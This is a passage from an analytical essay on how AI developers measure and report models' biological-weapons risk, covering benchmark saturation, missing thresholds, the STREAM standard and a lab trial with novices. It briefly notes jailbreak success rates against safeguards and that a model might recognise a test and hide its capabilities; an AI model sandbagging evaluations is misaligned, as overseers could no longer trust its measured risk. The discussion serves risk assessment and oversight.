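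| Model | Multiple-choice results | Alert threshold for weapons | Main evidence cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, June 2025 | Higher than earlier Gemini models on every set | Not reached | Experts' reading of open-ended answers |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, August 2025 | Higher again on every set | Reached | Expert red-teaming and general capabilities |
| Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | Higher on LAB-Bench, no significant change on VCT | Not reached | Red-teaming, open-ended questions, a trial with people and outside tests |

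Google DeepMind had revised its framework in September, between the two models. The critical level now covers a model that helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale. Google DeepMind considers this better calibrated to real-world harm. There is a good case for the change, because a model's abilities in isolation were only a stand-in for harm, but it came after a model had reached the old alert threshold. Google DeepMind doesn't report whether Gemini 3 Pro would have reached the old threshold, or whether Deep Think would have reached the new one. Either result would have helped outsiders work out how much of the difference came from the models rather than the new rules.

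The expert evidence on Gemini 3 Pro was also much more reassuring than the red-teamers' findings on Deep Think. Red-teamers compared the model's help to short summaries of what an attacker could find on the internet, and found minimal uplift, mostly saved time. Outside testers thought it could save time for people with technical training but gave little help to people with less training and sometimes set them back. Google DeepMind still kept safeguards in place for Gemini 3 Pro as a precaution.

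In the same report, Google DeepMind describes multiple-choice scores as "high-level signals" and does not list them among the evidence for its overall conclusion. Less than six months earlier, multiple-choice tests were one of the two kinds of internal test it reported for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, keeps the critical level and adds a lower "tracked" level for help that creates a material risk of significant but not severe harm. Google DeepMind may base its alert thresholds on test results, expert assessments and other information, so they need not involve an exam score. If a model reaches an alert threshold but remains far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable, the company can update the threshold. That is reasonable if the threshold was badly set, but outsiders can't judge whether it was if they never knew what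 it was.

Google DeepMind's page for the later Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon includes scores for coding, mathematics, cybersecurity and other areas, but none for hazardous biology. The company does not report there whether either model reached the alert threshold for weapons. It describes Argon as designed to refuse harmful requests while allowing legitimate research.

### xAI's knowledge scores and answer rates

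In June 2025 Ho and Berg could find no biological test results from xAI, only a draft of its Risk Management Framework, according to which the company had "examined utilizing" four such tests. Two months later, xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) gave scores on three of them, with the model's safeguards removed. By April 2026 xAI had dropped BioLP-bench and added three parts of LAB-Bench, including FigQA, which covers scientific figures.

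| Test | Grok 4 through the API, August 2025 | Grok 4 on the web, August 2025 | Grok 4 as reported in April 2026 | Grok 4.20, April 2026 | Human baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 87% | 88% | 87% | 91% | 61% |
| VCT | 60% | 71% | 55% | 54% | 22% |
| BioLP-bench | 47% | 44% | Not given | Not given | 38% |
| ProtocolQA | Not given | Not given | 76% | 79% | 79% |
| Cloning Scenarios | Not given | Not given | 45% | 67% | 60% |
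| FigQA | Not given | Not given | 29% | 66% | 77% |

xAI called Grok 4's performance on protocols and virology "superhuman". It then put filters against biological weapons on all its products and gave the model's strong biological capabilities as the reason. Anthropic had also beaten the virologists' baseline with its models, but took that as a sign that the test was saturated and cited other evidence when it added safeguards. xAI's more direct approach has something going for it, since filters are a fairly cheap precaution.

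The virology comparison is loose, though, because in August xAI used only the text questions, whereas the virologists' 22% comes from a test that often includes images. xAI also didn't explain why Grok 4 scored 11 points higher on the web than through the API (the service that lets other companies build on the model), or why the April figure is lower than both. These discrepancies don't affect xAI's argument, because all three scores are far above 22%, but they would matter a lot to a company that had set a limit at, say, 65%.

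The Grok 4 card contains no such limit. xAI wrote that a high score shows greater capability to enable weapons development but "not necessarily increased risk", and it relies on safeguards to argue that the risk is low. It measures those safeguards mainly by the answer rate, the share of harmful requests that a model answers. xAI wrote thousands of these requests in six languages, about many kinds of serious crime, and had another model grade the responses. Grok 4's answer rate rounded to 0%, and it was at most 1% when xAI added common tricks for getting around refusals.

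The answer rate has advantages over a knowledge score. It measures the product people use, including its safeguards, and xAI can lower it without making the model worse at biology. A company that judges its models this way can release one that outscores every virologist on knowledge tests, as long as the model refuses dangerous requests.

But an overall answer rate of 1% could hide a serious problem with biology. If 5% of the requests concerned biological weapons, and the model answered a fifth of those and refused everything else, the overall rate would be 1%. If a trick works 1% of the time and attempts are independent, an attacker who tries it 100 times also has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. And a low answer rate is no reassurance if someone steals the model. xAI's safeguards for Grok 4 relied heavily on filters and on instructions it gave the model at the start of each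 conversation. A thief could remove both and would still have the knowledge that the exams measure.

It is also unclear how high an answer rate would have to be to delay a release. On AgentHarm, a public test of malicious tasks such as fraud and cybercrime that require several steps, Grok 4 had an answer rate of 14%. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports 30% for Grok 4.20. xAI released the model anyway, noting that it refused most of these tasks and promising to explore further safeguards, so any limit xAI had for AgentHarm was at least 30%. AgentHarm isn't a biology test, however, and Grok 4.20 still refused almost all harmful requests in ordinary chat.

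xAI had kept the same general approach in between. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), from September, again divides the tests into potential for abuse, concerning tendencies and dual-use capabilities, meaning those with both harmless and harmful uses.

xAI writes in the Grok 4.20 card that the model did worse than people on Cloning Scenarios, but in the card's table the model scored 67% and people scored 60%. If xAI used the same 33 questions as OpenAI, the difference is only two or three questions. Correcting the error would not change xAI's safeguards, because xAI had already added filters and did not make any safeguard depend on that score. The same error would be serious if a decision depended on the human baseline.

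A bigger omission is that xAI tested Grok 4.20's knowledge of biology only as a single agent, although customers can also use it as several agents working together. If the agents do better together, as xAI presumably intends, the published scores are too low for that mode.

### Meta's open models

An answer rate is much less useful for a model like Meta's Llama 4, which anyone can download. Users can retrain it to stop refusing, so the safety of releasing it depends mostly on what it can do. Ho and Berg found that Meta reported testing Llama 4 for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive risks, but said only that the testing included red-teaming. Readers couldn't tell whether Meta had used any of the common question sets. For the older Llama 3, Meta had run a text-based uplift trial. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, a study of eight release documents from OpenAI,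 Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, notes that companies use such documents to account to the public for their models, even when the evidence that matters most to a decision stays inside the company.

Meta gave more detail about a smaller model that it also released for download. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* compared this coding model with other models on BioLP-bench and concluded that releasing it would add no serious risk beyond those that existing models already posed. This kind of comparison uses the best model already available as the threshold.

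The argument for this is that Meta protects nobody by withholding a model if attackers can already download one at least as good. However, each release that is slightly better than the last raises the baseline for judging the next one. This is Anthropic's "frog-boiling" problem, except that the steps are taken by different companies and none is responsible for the total. When Google DeepMind judges whether the risk left after safeguards is acceptable, it also allows itself to consider whether other public models are as capable and less well protected.

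### The developers that had published nothing

Ho and Berg reviewed eight developers in June 2025 and found that four of them (xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek) had released no information about whether they had tested their models for biological risk. In July, the Future of Life Institute likewise recorded no biological or chemical tests for DeepSeek's R1 model. xAI first released this information in August, in its Grok 4 model card.

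A company that publishes no test results may still have run tests, and outsiders can run some of their own. Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek have all released models for download, so anyone can test them on the public WMDP and LAB-Bench questions. RAND, an American research organisation, had analysed more than 30 language models by the time of Ho and Berg's review. But people rarely learn how one developer's model does on another developer's private tests, so comparisons between companies rely mostly on the public question sets, which models had largely saturated by the time of the review.

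## 2025: criticism of scores reported without thresholds, and the replies

For many of the biology scores they published in 2024 and 2025, developers didn't say what score would have led them to a different decision. Often they didn't report how experts did on the same questions either. A reader who saw that a model got 69% or 81% on a test couldn't tell whether the result mattered to the developer's decision or, when there was no expert score, whether it was good.

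Readers who see a score without a threshold can't tell how close the model is to the level its developer considers dangerous, or whether the score affected the developer's conclusion at all. For example, a developer might report a score of 72% and conclude that its model is below the dangerous level. If it would have concluded otherwise at 75%, its next model will probably reach that score, and governments should prepare for that now. If it would have done so only at 95%, governments may have more time. If no score would have changed its conclusion, the conclusion did not depend on the test.

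Righetti had raised both problems in his critique of o1-preview. In 2025, Zach Stein-Perlman extended the complaint to the whole industry in AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*. He wrote that companies often reported results that looked strong and usually didn't explain why those results indicated safety. When OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of helping novices, it did not explain how it had reached that view or what results would change it. He also thought that companies' tests brought out less of their models' ability than they could have, and that outsiders could not tell how much less.

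### What STREAM asks for

In August 2025 McCaslin and colleagues published STREAM, a reporting standard that addresses complaints like these. They based it largely on Righetti's checklist for reading weapons tests, and revised it after comments from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. The standard has 28 criteria in six groups.

| Group | Criteria | What a developer should report |
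|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The threat the test concerns, the results that would rule a capability in or out, and an example question |
| Test construction and marking | 9 | The number and format of the questions, the origin of the answer key, and how people or models marked the answers |
| Elicitation | 3 | The version of the model, the safeguards active during the test, and how testers tried to get the best out of it |
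| Model performance | 3 | Scores, margins of error, and results under other conditions |
| Baselines | 5 | How people did and under what conditions, or a reason for having no human comparison and something to use instead |
| Interpretation | 5 | The conclusion, what would have falsified it, a forecast, the time allowed for review, and any disagreements |

Two of the criteria address the missing threshold. One, on ruling a capability in or out, applies to each test separately. At a minimum, the developer has to state whether a score on the test could be strong evidence that the model has or lacks the capability. For full credit, it also has to give the score ranges that would count as such evidence, justify them, and state whether it chose them before running the test. If the test contributes little to the safety assessment, the developer can get full credit by saying only that, as OpenAI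 could have done for GPT-4o's 69% on the tacit knowledge test.

McCaslin and colleagues illustrate the criterion with an invented multiple-choice test on laboratory troubleshooting, on which novices with undergraduate science degrees score 60%. A score below 60% is strong evidence that a model lacks expert-level troubleshooting ability. Because the test is easy, a score of 60% or more is only minor evidence that the model has that ability, and the developer has to test it further.

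The falsification criterion requires the developer to state what results or other evidence would have significantly changed its overall conclusion. For full credit, the developer must also state whether it had registered this beforehand, either publicly or with a credible third party. McCaslin and colleagues want this because a company under commercial pressure might otherwise change its standards after seeing the results.

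In their example, an invented developer tells the British and American government testing institutes in advance that it will raise its model's risk tier if the model meets at least three of five conditions:

- it beats the average expert on at least two question sets
- it raises novices' performance by at least 30 percentage points
- red-teamers get past its safeguards at least 40% of the time
- internal testers find a major increase in the threat in at least four scenarios
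- more than half of a panel of experts want stricter safeguards

This rule is questionable. If a model raised novices' performance by 60 points and every expert on the panel wanted stricter safeguards, but the model met no other condition, the developer would leave the tier unchanged. Still, publishing the rule lets people criticize it, and anyone who sees it before the results can point out this problem while there is still time to fix it.

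A developer needs both criteria because separate thresholds don't determine what it will decide. It can publish a threshold for each of ten tests without saying what it will do if the model passes six of them. Anthropic was in roughly this position with Claude Opus 4, which exceeded a rule-in threshold on one long-form task and missed the thresholds on several other tests.

STREAM covers only the quality of the reporting. McCaslin and colleagues warn that a developer can satisfy it with badly flawed tests, and that nobody should use it to judge whether a model is safe. It seems possible, for example, to meet the minimum on falsification by writing that only a perfect score on every test would have changed the conclusion, though readers could at least see that this standard was absurd.

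### Three system cards measured against STREAM

In October 2025 Reed and colleagues compared OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4, and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro against STREAM. All three reports came out between April and June, before STREAM existed, so the companies could not have followed it. Reed and colleagues chose these reports partly because they were unusually detailed. Some other companies had published no report on their flagship model, or too little about biology and chemistry to compare. Reed and both colleagues had helped write STREAM, so they were judging the companies by their own idea of good practice.

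Three assessors marked each set of biology or chemistry questions separately. They left out red-teaming and trials with people, which this version of STREAM does not cover. For most tests, two of them independently decided whether the developer had satisfied, partly satisfied or not satisfied each criterion. All three then met to settle disagreements, in a few cases by vote. Only one person did the first assessment of the Gemini report, for lack of time. They sent each company's safety team a summary and invited objections before finalising the marks.

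| Report | Test | Criteria at least partly satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | ProtocolQA, free text | 11 of 20 |
| o3 | Long written questions on biological threats | 8 of 22 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Four parts of LAB-Bench (its best result) | 11 of 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | SecureBio's virology questions and WMDP (its best results) | 5 of 19 |

The totals differ because some criteria apply only to tests that need a marker or have a human baseline. The 20 and the 23 seem to have been swapped. Free-text answers need a marker, which adds three criteria that don't apply to the multiple-choice LAB-Bench. Either way, OpenAI and Anthropic at least partly satisfied about half the criteria on these tests, and Google DeepMind about a quarter on its best test.

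For 16 of the 23 criteria, at least one developer had reported at least some of the information, and for eight of those, at least one had reported all of it. So the developers could have improved their reporting considerably by copying one another. For SecureBio's virology questions, for instance, Google DeepMind reported labelled confidence intervals but no human baseline, while OpenAI and Anthropic reported a human baseline but no confidence intervals.

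None of the three companies met the other seven criteria on any test. Reed and colleagues single out three of the seven: an example question, full details of how testers elicited the model's best performance, and concrete conditions that would have falsified the conclusion.

The lack of an example question matters most when the test is private, as with Anthropic's 33 questions on biological weapons. Reed and colleagues couldn't tell from the system card whether those questions tested factual recall or reasoning and planning, or how technical an answer had to be. Anthropic did publish a threshold for this test, but readers who have never seen a question can't judge how demanding that threshold is.

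On falsification, Reed and colleagues note that OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" internally, and they suggest publishing more about them. Anthropic already published a threshold for each test, but it did not explain how it would combine the results, and so which set of results would have changed its conclusion.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro beside the experts

Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores only with those of earlier Gemini models. This showed that the new model was somewhat better, but not whether it was good. McCaslin and colleagues warn that such comparisons can have a ratcheting effect, which Anthropic called frog-boiling.

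Reed and colleagues redrew Google DeepMind's chart with experts' scores added. They took the experts' scores from SecureBio's paper on the virology test, FutureHouse's paper on LAB-Bench, and a RAND working paper that covers WMDP. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better than the experts on three of the six tests, and on the other three the difference was plausibly within the margin of error.

Reed and colleagues suggest that the natural threshold for ruling out risk is a score below the experts'. None of the six tests ruled out risk by that standard. The threshold is also lenient for a claim about helping novices, which is why the hypothetical developer in STREAM's example uses the novices' score instead.

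Reed and colleagues acknowledge that the virology comparison is flawed because the virologists' score comes from the harder multiple-response version, whereas Gemini answered single-select questions. With five options per question, random guessing would score 20% on Gemini's version, close to the virologists' 22.1% on theirs.

If Google DeepMind used the same SecureBio single-select questions as OpenAI, the 40% human average that OpenAI reported for them would be a better comparison. Even GPT-4o beat that average, so Gemini 2.5 Pro very probably did too, though its lead would be smaller.

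With no help from the exams, Google DeepMind's reassurance had to come from the experts who read the model's open-ended answers.

### How much of this has to stay secret

The main defence of reporting so little is that the missing details could help an attacker. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had already discussed which details to publish through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body they founded with Microsoft. The Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, a brief from March 2025, divides information into three tiers. Its recommendations reflect "preliminary thinking" among the members, and it allows exceptions where the results themselves are dangerous.

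Under the brief, developers can publish their general methods, their main scores and the risk level they settled on. They should also publish one example question from each question set, with hazardous details such as a virus's name removed. They should share fully specified threat models and detailed interpretations of the results only with trusted networks, such as government agencies and other developers. Private datasets and specific weaknesses in a model should go only to those who need them, mainly the developer, the testers and national security officials.

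Secrecy is therefore a weak reason for leaving out example questions. The three companies' own industry body had recommended publishing one per question set, but within about three months all three had published reports without any. OpenAI had already published a partly redacted example with its early-warning study in January 2024.

Contamination is a second worry, because future models may train on anything a developer publishes. Publishing a single question would have little effect on scores. A model that memorised it would gain at most 3 percentage points on a 33-question test and 0.3 on a 350-question test. The developer could also drop that question from later tests.

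Secrecy is a better argument against publishing a detailed interpretation of the results than against publishing a threshold. An explanation of why a score is dangerous could reveal to an attacker which steps the model is good at, but a threshold needn't include that explanation. If OpenAI has already published that a model scored 72% on the tacit knowledge test, adding that 85% would have triggered a review reveals nothing about biology.

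Some experts cited in the same brief think companies should disclose more when they claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability, partly because, if the claim is true, disclosure would reveal less that is dangerous. This reasoning would have applied to o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which their developers rated below the relevant thresholds. For a model that has crossed a threshold, the brief allows a developer to keep most of the potentially harmful details private and publish little more than the overall risk level.

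Ho and Berg accept that there are difficult tradeoffs, but doubt that secrecy explains every omission. They point out that companies leave out details that seem important and harmless to publish, such as the range of possible scores in Anthropic's acquisition-planning trial, whether testers elicited the model's abilities well enough, and who did the red-teaming. Companies also have an incentive to test or report too little, since finding a dangerous capability creates extra work. For that reason, Ho and Berg think readers might place more trust in tests by third parties.

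Elicitation, or how developers enhance a model for testing, is the most debatable item on their list. Many of the experts the Forum consulted wanted developers to publish their methods, but there was no consensus because the same techniques could help an attacker.

As a compromise, STREAM allows a developer to leave a sensitive detail out of its public report without losing credit if it gives the detail to an independent third party and includes a statement from that party. Readers then have to trust the third party instead, so they need to know who paid it and what it saw. In its published principles for assessing models, SecureBio promises to disclose whether it received funding and which versions of a model it could use, and to refuse funding that depends on the results.

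### Whether a threshold would be arbitrary

A developer could reply that any threshold would be made up, because nobody knows what exam score makes a model dangerous. OpenAI had admitted something similar about its own trial in 2024. Anthropic had to explain why passing its VCT threshold meant little. A developer that publishes a threshold may have to choose between adding safeguards it considers unnecessary and appearing to break its word.

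Reed and colleagues concede much of this, accepting that companies may have good reasons to weigh all the evidence together instead of following a formula, and that such a judgment is hard to register in advance. They ask developers to publish beforehand an indicative set of results that would suggest a substantially higher risk than expected, rather than a binding threshold. A developer could still change its interpretation afterwards, but STREAM would require it to acknowledge the change openly.

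I think this answer is sufficient. Even an arbitrary threshold is useful if the developer chose it before seeing the results, because the developer can't have picked the number to suit them. If the developer later decides the threshold was wrong, it has to give a reason, which readers can judge.

Developers can also fairly reply that the complaint doesn't apply equally to all of them. Ho and Berg credited Anthropic for its concrete thresholds. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute compared what eight companies had published about their tests. The details it listed for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 included thresholds for ruling a risk in or out. It listed human baselines and quantitative metrics for OpenAI's GPT-5, and benchmarks and metrics for xAI's Grok 4, but no such thresholds for either.

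The institute also credited Google DeepMind with human and expert baselines for Gemini 2.5 Pro, although Reed and colleagues had found no expert scores beside the model's biology and chemistry results. The institute may have counted baselines in another form or from elsewhere in Google DeepMind's reports. Its table recorded only whether a company had baselines, so readers can't tell from it whether the relevant baseline appeared next to the score.

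Later in 2025, Stein-Perlman observed that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had all come to say that their best models might have dangerous biological capabilities. A company that says this no longer needs an exam score to show that its model can't help a novice, but has to show that its safeguards work. The same problem arises again at the next capability level. Anthropic, for instance, still has to argue that its models fall short of ASL-4.

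### What the law requires

Neither California's nor the European Union's rules on thresholds require a developer to publish a pass mark for each test. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework. The framework must describe how they define and assess their thresholds for deciding whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, including by giving expert-level help with a biological weapon. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and the results. They can redact information to protect trade secrets or public safety.

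A developer could probably comply with the law by describing its threshold only in words, as "significant help to a novice", and then reporting that its model was below it. Readers would then be little better able to interpret a multiple-choice score than they were in 2024. The law does make it harder for a developer to publish no threshold at all.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closer to STREAM's falsification criterion. Companies can sign the code to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, although Meta declined to. Signatories define measurable risk tiers based on what a model can do, and explain how they decide whether a risk is acceptable. METR (2025), a nonprofit that tests AI models, published a template for a safety framework under the code, with sections on accepting risk and on when the developer expects to reach higher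 tiers.

Signatories must also explain to the EU's AI Office why they consider the risk from a model acceptable, and under what foreseeable conditions that justification would no longer hold. The public may see only a summary, with sensitive material removed.

STREAM remains voluntary. McCaslin and colleagues called it version 1 and expected to revise it. A newer framework, *Evaluation Cards* (2026), lists STREAM among its predecessors but is designed to be more permissive than STREAM's checklist.

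Some reporting has come closer to meeting STREAM's criteria. SecureBio's 2026 report on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 states that a pre-release version scored 52.0% (plus or minus 0.3 points) on the 322 VCT questions, outscored every expert who took the test, and refused no questions. The margin presumably reflects differences between repeated runs, since treating the 322 questions as a sample would give a margin of about 5 points. SecureBio can report all of this as an outside tester, but only OpenAI can state what score would have changed its decision.

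## 2025 and 2026: saturated tests and trials with people

A published threshold is useful only while some models still score below it. By June 2025, few leading models scored below the experts on public biology tests. Ho and Berg plotted scores on eleven question sets, taking much of their data from a paper Justen had published the month before. Models mostly scored below the experts in early 2023 but clearly above them on most sets about two years later.

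| Test | Experts | Late 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 60.5% | 86% (o1) | 87% (Grok 4) | 91% (Grok 4.20) |
| ProtocolQA, multiple-choice | About 79% | 81% (o1-preview) | 76% (Grok 4) | 79% (Grok 4.20) |
| Cloning Scenarios | 60% | 39% (o1-preview) | 55% (Claude Opus 4) | 67% (Grok 4.20) |
| VCT, multiple-response | 22.1% | 35% (o1) | 44% (o3) | 52% (GPT-5.5) |

Developers tested these models in different ways, so a gap of a few points means little, but the general pattern is clear. WMDP scores can barely rise further, and some of the remaining nine points probably belong to questions with wrong or disputed answers. ProtocolQA scores haven't risen since September 2024. Models and experts both get about 80% on it, which could be because a fifth of the questions are faulty, but that is a guess.

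Of these tests, only VCT still separates better models from worse ones. But Anthropic reports that Claude's VCT score rose from below the virologists' score to comfortably above it within a year.

These question sets made up much of what developers ran. Ho and Berg put their share at about 40% of Anthropic's biological tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's, but these percentages come from small numbers of tests and change with the method of counting. For Claude Opus 4, four of ten tests had fixed answers and automatic marking if the four parts of LAB-Bench count as one test, or seven of thirteen (54%) if they count separately. For o3 and o4-mini, two of four tests had fixed answers and automatic marking, but a program also marked the open-ended answers in a third, so 75% of the tests were marked automatically. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, four of five tests had fixed answers and automatic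 marking.

Multiple-choice questions could make up a large share of a developer's tests without having much influence on its decisions. Google DeepMind had the highest share but still relied on expert judgment for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### The sceptics' case

When models saturate a test, they may have caught up with specialists, so that novices can now get help that once required knowing one. Ho and Berg give this as one possible interpretation, under which some amateurs were plausibly just becoming able to make a weapon with AI. Alternatively, the questions may never have measured what stops people, such as manual skill, equipment and materials, in which case a score of 90% is no more worrying than a score of 60%.

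Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, make the most careful case for the second reading. They describe an attack as a series of stages, from forming a harmful intention, through designing and producing a living agent, to releasing it, and an attacker has to complete all of them. A chatbot that supplies information helps mainly with the early stages, while the later ones require specialist training, a well-resourced laboratory and hard-to-get materials. They cite estimates that only about 30,000 people in the world have the necessary skills and access.

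A hypothetical example shows why this argument has force. Suppose half of attackers with a search engine find the necessary information, and only one in a thousand of those completes the other stages. The overall chance of success is 0.05%, and even perfect information would raise it only to 0.1%. If 90% could already find the information with a search engine, perfect information would raise the overall chance by only about a ninth. On this view, a knowledge test measures progress on a stage that was never the main obstacle.

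Peppin and colleagues also reviewed the four published studies in which people had planned attacks or researched threats with a language model. The earliest had no comparison group that used only the internet. In a RAND study, 45 people worked in groups, and the groups with a model did not write significantly better plans than the groups without one. OpenAI's January 2024 study found no significant difference either. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" for Claude 3 but did not make clear whether it was statistically significant. Nobody had tested whether better information led to more success at the later stages.

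The review is weaker as evidence that models were harmless. A small study that finds no significant effect may have missed a real one, as OpenAI's could easily have done, and all four studies used models from early 2024 or before. Several members of the team worked for Cohere or Mistral, which develop language models and would bear the cost of stricter testing. Peppin and colleagues do say it would be irresponsible to dismiss the possibility that AI increases the risk, and they describe harm from AI as a future risk, not an immediate threat.

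The chain argument also assumes that models help only with information. A model that can work out why an experiment failed can also help with the laboratory stage, which is where the sceptics themselves think the obstacle lies. Peppin and colleagues mention this possibility and note that there was little research on it.

Equipment is a separate problem. Virologists quoted by Ho and Berg say that a suitable laboratory is expensive to assemble and hard to acquire without anyone noticing, but many people already have access to one.

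### The case for keeping the question sets

SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* argues against dropping saturated tests and relying on laboratory trials instead, even though saturated tests provide so little information. It ranks evidence in four tiers, from least to most convincing: theoretical arguments, tests of the model alone, trials in which people do real laboratory work, and actual attacks or near misses. Evidence in each higher tier is also harder to obtain. Tests of the model alone range from simple exams to long tasks in a simulated research environment.

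The argument rests mainly on cost. SecureBio estimates that developing a question set costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars, and that running it on a new model costs a fraction of that. A laboratory trial large enough to be informative costs millions. Researchers might manage one a year, but they can't run one for every release, so anyone who dismisses question sets altogether is asking for evidence that nobody can supply often enough. SecureBio compares the tests to the cell experiments that drug developers run before a clinical trial.

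A low score can also help to rule out a danger. Once a test is saturated, a harder one can serve this purpose instead. Researchers can still follow the trend from the old test to the new one as long as some models have taken both.

SecureBio created VCT and so has an interest in defending such tests, but it acknowledges their problems. A developer could train a model to do badly on a dangerous-capability test while the capability kept growing. A model might also recognise a test and hide what it can do. SecureBio calls the link between scores and harm "poorly understood".

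The proposal includes a way to connect the two kinds of evidence, which SecureBio calls "correlates of uplift". The idea resembles a method in vaccine research, where researchers sometimes measure antibody levels in the blood because earlier trials have shown which levels go with protection. Researchers would run a few good laboratory trials, find out which test scores went with success at the bench, and then use those scores to estimate the effect of later models. Until someone runs those trials, a score of 50% on VCT can't be used to make such an estimate.

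### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial so far, which ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from 26 June to 22 August 2025. The trial gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience up to 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. Most were undergraduates, and about half studied biological subjects. The Frontier Model Forum, the charity Sentinel Bio and the Packard Foundation funded the work. Luca Righetti, who had criticised OpenAI's evidence on o1-preview in 2024, was one of the two senior authors.

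Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and AI models, and 76 to use the internet alone. The first group could choose among the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology. The researchers had picked those companies partly because their models scored well on ProtocolQA, VCT and Cloning Scenarios, so the trial came close to testing directly whether models with high scores on those tests help people do laboratory work.

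The five tasks were handling small volumes of liquid, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. Together they resembled the work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence, but the researchers used safe materials and kept the tasks separate. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, so they had to work out a method and choose the right supplies from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try as often as they liked. The people assessing the samples did not know who had used a model.

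Before the trial began, the researchers registered completion of the three middle tasks as their main measure. Four people with access to models (5.2%) and five people without it (6.6%) completed all three.

| Task | Success with models divided by success without | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Three middle tasks together | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Handling liquids | 1.05 | 0.89 to 1.25 |
| Growing cells | 1.25 | 0.97 to 1.62 |
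| Assembling DNA | 0.85 | 0.42 to 1.69 |
| Producing a harmless virus | 1.54 | 0.72 to 3.29 |
| Measuring RNA | 1.58 | 0.57 to 4.43 |

None of these differences is statistically significant. The closest is for growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, that difference was significant (79.7% against 62.5%), although the researchers did not adjust for testing several tasks. The group with models also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner.

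Models seem to have helped people get started. Hong and colleagues divided the last four tasks into 22 steps. For every step except the final one in assembling DNA, the share of people who reached it was larger in the group with models.

In the chat logs, models often gave participants wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong supplies, which may explain why that task went differently. People with models submitted their first request for materials sooner than the others, but they did not submit a correct one any sooner. These results fit the exam scores fairly well, because Claude Opus 4 still scored below the experts on Cloning Scenarios at the time. One match between a test and a task is far too little to establish a correlate of uplift, but it is the kind of match SecureBio hopes to find.

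Participants with models sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. A video can show what healthy cells look like, which is hard to explain in text. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells than people who used them less. Over the eight weeks, people with models became less convinced that the models were helping, while people without them became more convinced that a model would have helped.

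Hong and colleagues offer two explanations, which could both be true, for the gap between exam and laboratory results. First, experts write exam questions in expert language, while a novice may not know what to ask or may not notice when an answer is wrong. Exams would then overstate how much a model helps beginners. Second, participants may have been poor at using the models despite four hours of training. For example, 40% of them never uploaded an image. In that case, the trial would understate how much a model could help a beginner who had learned to use it well.

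### What nine completions can rule out

Only nine of the 153 participants (about 6%) completed the three tasks, so the main result is consistent with models either hindering participants or helping them considerably. The researchers had planned the trial assuming that 18.8% would succeed without models and 40.4% with them. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%.

In absolute terms, the trial rules out both the gain of 21.6 percentage points that its designers expected and the 15 points that the forecasters predicted. The 95% interval for the difference between the groups runs from 9.9 points worse with models to 6.9 points better.

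However, the trial can't rule out a doubling, because doubling a success rate of 6.6% adds only 6.6 points. The ratio may matter more than the difference in points to someone worried about attackers, because if models doubled the number of people who could make a weapon, they would double the number of potential attackers, even if there were few before.

The internet group had five successes, so the group with models would have needed 13 for a significant result on the trial's own statistical test. Hong and colleagues calculated that if models had doubled the odds of success, raising the rate from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have had a 36% chance of detecting the effect.

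After the trial, the researchers fitted a statistical model that combined all five tasks and allowed for differences in people's skill. They estimated that AI models raise success on a typical task of this kind by a factor of about 1.4 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with a probability of about 86% that there is at least some benefit. (The upper limit happens to equal the one for the main result, but the two measure different things.) The estimate of 1.4 is the trial's most useful number, but it deserves some caution because the researchers chose the method after seeing how few people had succeeded and had only five tasks from which to generalise.

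An attacker also has to complete several tasks, so a model's overall benefit could exceed the upper limit of 2.62 for one task. If three tasks were independent and a model made success at each 1.4 times as likely, success at all three would be 2.7 times as likely (1.4³). At the upper limit for each task, it would be 18 times as likely. There was no sign of such compounding in the trial. The same statistical model estimates the benefit for the three middle tasks together at 1.32 times, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. One likely reason is that everyone had to get through the DNA task, where models did not help.

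The results don't entirely favour the sceptics either. More than half of the novices without models managed to grow cells, which supposedly depends on skills that people learn from a mentor. That is evidence against treating manual skill as a barrier that keeps nearly all beginners out. Most participants failed at assembling DNA and producing a virus, but the trouble with assembling DNA came at least partly from choosing sequences and supplies, and newer models may do much better at that.

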